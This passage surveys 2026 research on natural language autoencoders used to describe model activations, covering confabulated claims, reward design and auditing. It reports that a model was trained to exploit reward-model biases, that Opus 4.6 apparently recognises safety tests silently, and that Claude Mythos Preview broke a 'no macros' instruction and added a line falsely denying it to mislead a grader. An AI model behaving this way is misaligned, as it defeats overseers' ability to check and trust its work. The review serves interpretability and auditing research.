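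The descriptions of the first conversation supported only the narrow claim that the model associated this user with Russian. The other four conversations showed that the pattern was not specific to Russian, and the hypothesis about translated prompts explained all five. Finding the training examples strongly supports that hypothesis, but only retraining without them would show that they caused the behavior. The case also doesn't show that an NLA was necessary, since Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.

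### Better reconstruction, more unsupported claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training. They had expected descriptions to become more accurate, as they should if true claims help the reconstructor most. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models with the same recipe and found that the rate of false claims rose.

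Lek and colleagues also tested whether descriptions could distinguish similar texts. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share the same words and theme, but a useful description should reveal who lent the book. For 658 pairs of similar texts, a language model used only a description to choose between two answers to a question such as "Who lent the book?" Without a description, it could only guess. With one, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 60 to 67 percent after the warm start, depending on the model under study, and 68 to 82 percent later in training. (These are geometric averages, converted from the logarithmic scores they report.) The descriptions therefore came to contain more specific information about their texts.

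Over the same period, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose on all three models. Lek and colleagues found the same combination of useful information and false claims in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly referred to a person's real name but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

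After the warm start, around two-thirds or more of the verbalizer's claims must already have been unsupported. The share ended at 78 to 84 percent in the retrained NLAs, and reconstruction training added at most 11 percentage points of that. The initial share was probably so high because the warm start teaches the verbalizer to write detailed summaries of a whole passage from one activation. If the activation doesn't contain the details, the verbalizer can only match the style of the summaries by inventing some.

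### Why the reward permits false claims

The reward depends only on how close R(d) is to h. Suppose a text about the Joseon court never names the king. The squared error might be 0.40 for the description "a historical record", 0.30 for "records of the Joseon dynasty", and 0.28 for "the text mentions King Jungjong of Joseon" (these numbers are invented). The name could reduce the error because it also suggests the sixteenth century and a royal court, both of which may be right. Training would then favor the third description, even though it is the only false one.

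Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence of this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error most, but deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. These averages were noisy, so the change in error is a poor test of any single claim.

The reconstructor also adapts to how the verbalizer uses words. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that descriptions can mislead every reader and still get a perfect reconstruction score. For example, if the verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would not change, but a person reading the descriptions would mix up cats and dogs.

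An experiment that Denamganaï cites comes close to this in practice. Researchers warm-started an NLA for a small Qwen model on deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for an ordinary NLA. But when a language model checked the claims against the text, it rated only 0.7 percent of them plausible, versus 7.6 percent for the ordinary NLA. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and these words may account for much of the reconstruction. The result still shows that two NLAs can have almost the same score when one makes plausible claims about ten times as often as the other.

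### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues identified another weakness of the reward, which is that it ignores some true information. A description is usually compatible with many activations. Because h and R(d) both have length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2h · R(d), and the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations compatible with the description. Information that doesn't change this average earns nothing.

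In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left average to zero, as do all four directions. The lowest possible error is therefore 2 with or without the description.

Their variant, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The copy is

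x = ah + bε, with a² + b² = 1,

where ε is random noise, and the reconstructor has to estimate ε. The reward is higher when the description makes this estimate more accurate, added up over noise levels from very low to very high. Suppose the true direction is right, but noise has moved the copy to a point almost as close to up. Without a description, the probability of "right" is about one half in their example. The description "horizontal" rules out "up" and raises it to more than 95 percent, so it now earns a reward.

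The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Model under study | Released NLA | Standard recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful for identifying properties of the text as descriptions from the standard recipe, with differences of less than one percentage point. On two of the three models, they were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

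It is less clear why the share of false claims fell. The new reward doesn't compare descriptions with the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still favor unsupported wording. Some of the improvement could come from Flow-NLA's other differences from the standard recipe, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, which makes the reward more stable. Even with Flow-NLA, well over half of the claims were unsupported.

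### Penalizing false claims directly

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a language model judge that rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, false claims became less common, but the descriptions also became vague. One text announced a university event involving the Korean Language Program, with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university.

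The second description is true but leaves out that a Korean language program was promoting its own work. Vague claims are less likely to be false, so a penalty on false claims can replace descriptions that are too specific with ones that are too broad. Bazzani and Mossing therefore used the judge only for the last 50 rounds of training, after 500 rounds without it. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

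They also changed the verbalizer's input. A standard NLA for Qwen3-8B receives an activation from layer 24 only, while theirs receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. Their NLA did better on most of their tests, such as finding a word that a model had been trained to keep secret, but no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

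During the first 100 rounds of training with the standard reward, descriptions got better at revealing the method behind a math answer or the period in which a book was written. They then got worse at both, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

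Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is a more basic problem than false details. They consider a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The second part explains what the activation does, but the first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

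The argument extends the distinction between what activates a unit and what the unit does, and it applies even to descriptions that make no false claims about the text. To learn whether the model is softening bad news, researchers need to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of their descriptions this way. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalized, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

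Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence in such cases comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The intervention also leaves open whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency to give a certain answer. This seems right, but the experiment does show a practical advantage of NLAs, since a researcher can turn a sentence into an intervention by editing a word. The method isn't very reliable yet. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, the model followed the change only about half the time.

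The dispute matters most when no independent check is available, as when Opus 4.6 sometimes seems to recognize a safety test without mentioning it. NLA descriptions referred to evaluations more often on tests than in ordinary use. When researchers made the tests more realistic, these references became less frequent or stayed equally frequent. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same results would appear if the activation represented an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark. "The model believes this is a test" may therefore be too specific, or name the wrong property. The NLA measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations. Those descriptions may have reflected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief about being tested.

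Denamganaï used real conversations to test the difference between identifying and explaining. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the full conversation. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches ranking with unrelated evidence and 1 is a perfect ranking.

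| Evidence | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% | About 25% |
| Full conversation | 92–100% | 92–100% |

Readers of the descriptions did much better when they only had to identify the conversation an account belonged to, scoring 58 to 74 percent for Qwen. Private codes did not explain the difference. For Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbalizer separated true accounts from false ones as well as the original did.

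These results look worse than those of Lek and colleagues, whose descriptions did help distinguish similar texts, but Denamganaï's test was harder. Lek and colleagues paired two separate texts and asked about one difference, which could be prominent. Denamganaï's false accounts changed only one or two details of a conversation, and a description of one token's activation may not mention those details.

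### False about the text but true of the model

A defender of NLAs can reply that these checks wrongly compare descriptions with the text. An NLA describes an activation, and a model may represent something that the text doesn't mention. Suppose a text about the Korean court in 1519 refers only to "the king". A model that knows Korean history could well represent Jungjong, who was king that year, as it reads. If it does, the description "The text mentions Jungjong" would be informative about the model even though it is false.

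Several experiments show that this can happen. Bazzani and Mossing added the direction for a concept to Qwen3-8B's activations while it read unrelated web pages, and NLAs could name the concept. Someone checking the NLAs' descriptions against the text would count the concept as a confabulation, although the researchers had added it to the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how their activations differed from those of the original models revealed the word in most cases.

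Bazzani and Mossing also collected English essays by writers with nine different native languages and removed any that directly revealed the writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify that language, using 32 different wordings of the question. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. The same was true for the age of bloggers and the historical period of books. A description may therefore correctly identify a writer as a native Korean speaker even when a judge can't point to anything in the essay that supports it.

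This evidence supports the reply in principle, but it doesn't show that a particular unsupported claim is true. The researchers in these experiments knew the right answer, and most users of an NLA won't. The three names that the NLA gave for Jonn Hart can't all be right, and nothing in the description indicates whether any of them reflects what the model represented. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer "Jungjong" from an activation that contains only "Joseon" and "sixteenth century". A researcher could change the date in the text to a year when someone else was king and see whether the name in the description changes, but that wouldn't show whether the model or the verbalizer had supplied the name. To find out, the researcher would have to ask the model who the king was, change the activation, and see whether the answer changed accordingly.

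The reply also limits what we can conclude from Lek and colleagues' figures. The figures exclude claims about the model's hidden computation and predictions about the next words, because the text can't confirm or refute them. The rate of 76 to 93 percent therefore doesn't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what a model is planning, but it does show that fluent, confident wording is no sign of accuracy.

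### What to take from a description

The best evidence that NLAs help at the general level comes from an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models scored this highly. An auditor won by discovering the motive behind its odd behaviors. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, while those without one won less than 3 percent.

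The NLA didn't help auditors find significantly more of the individual behaviors. It mainly helped them connect a behavior they had already found, such as the chocolate, to the general idea of reward model bias. SAEs had features for individual biases but none for the general idea. The level of abstraction also depended on which layer the NLA read. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

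A recurring theme is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about what the model represents at that layer, especially if the theme is absent from descriptions of similar texts. The absence of a theme is much weaker evidence that the model does not represent it. Auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85 percent of games. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a simple linear classifier could tell from the activations whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

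Names, numbers and quotations need checking one by one. Those that concern the prompt are quick to check, and an invented detail may still be a clue to the theme. Claims about the model's purpose are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The claim that the model was thinking about grading is more general and therefore safer. Researchers could test the claim about misleading the grader by removing every sign of grading from the prompt and seeing whether the model still adds the false line.
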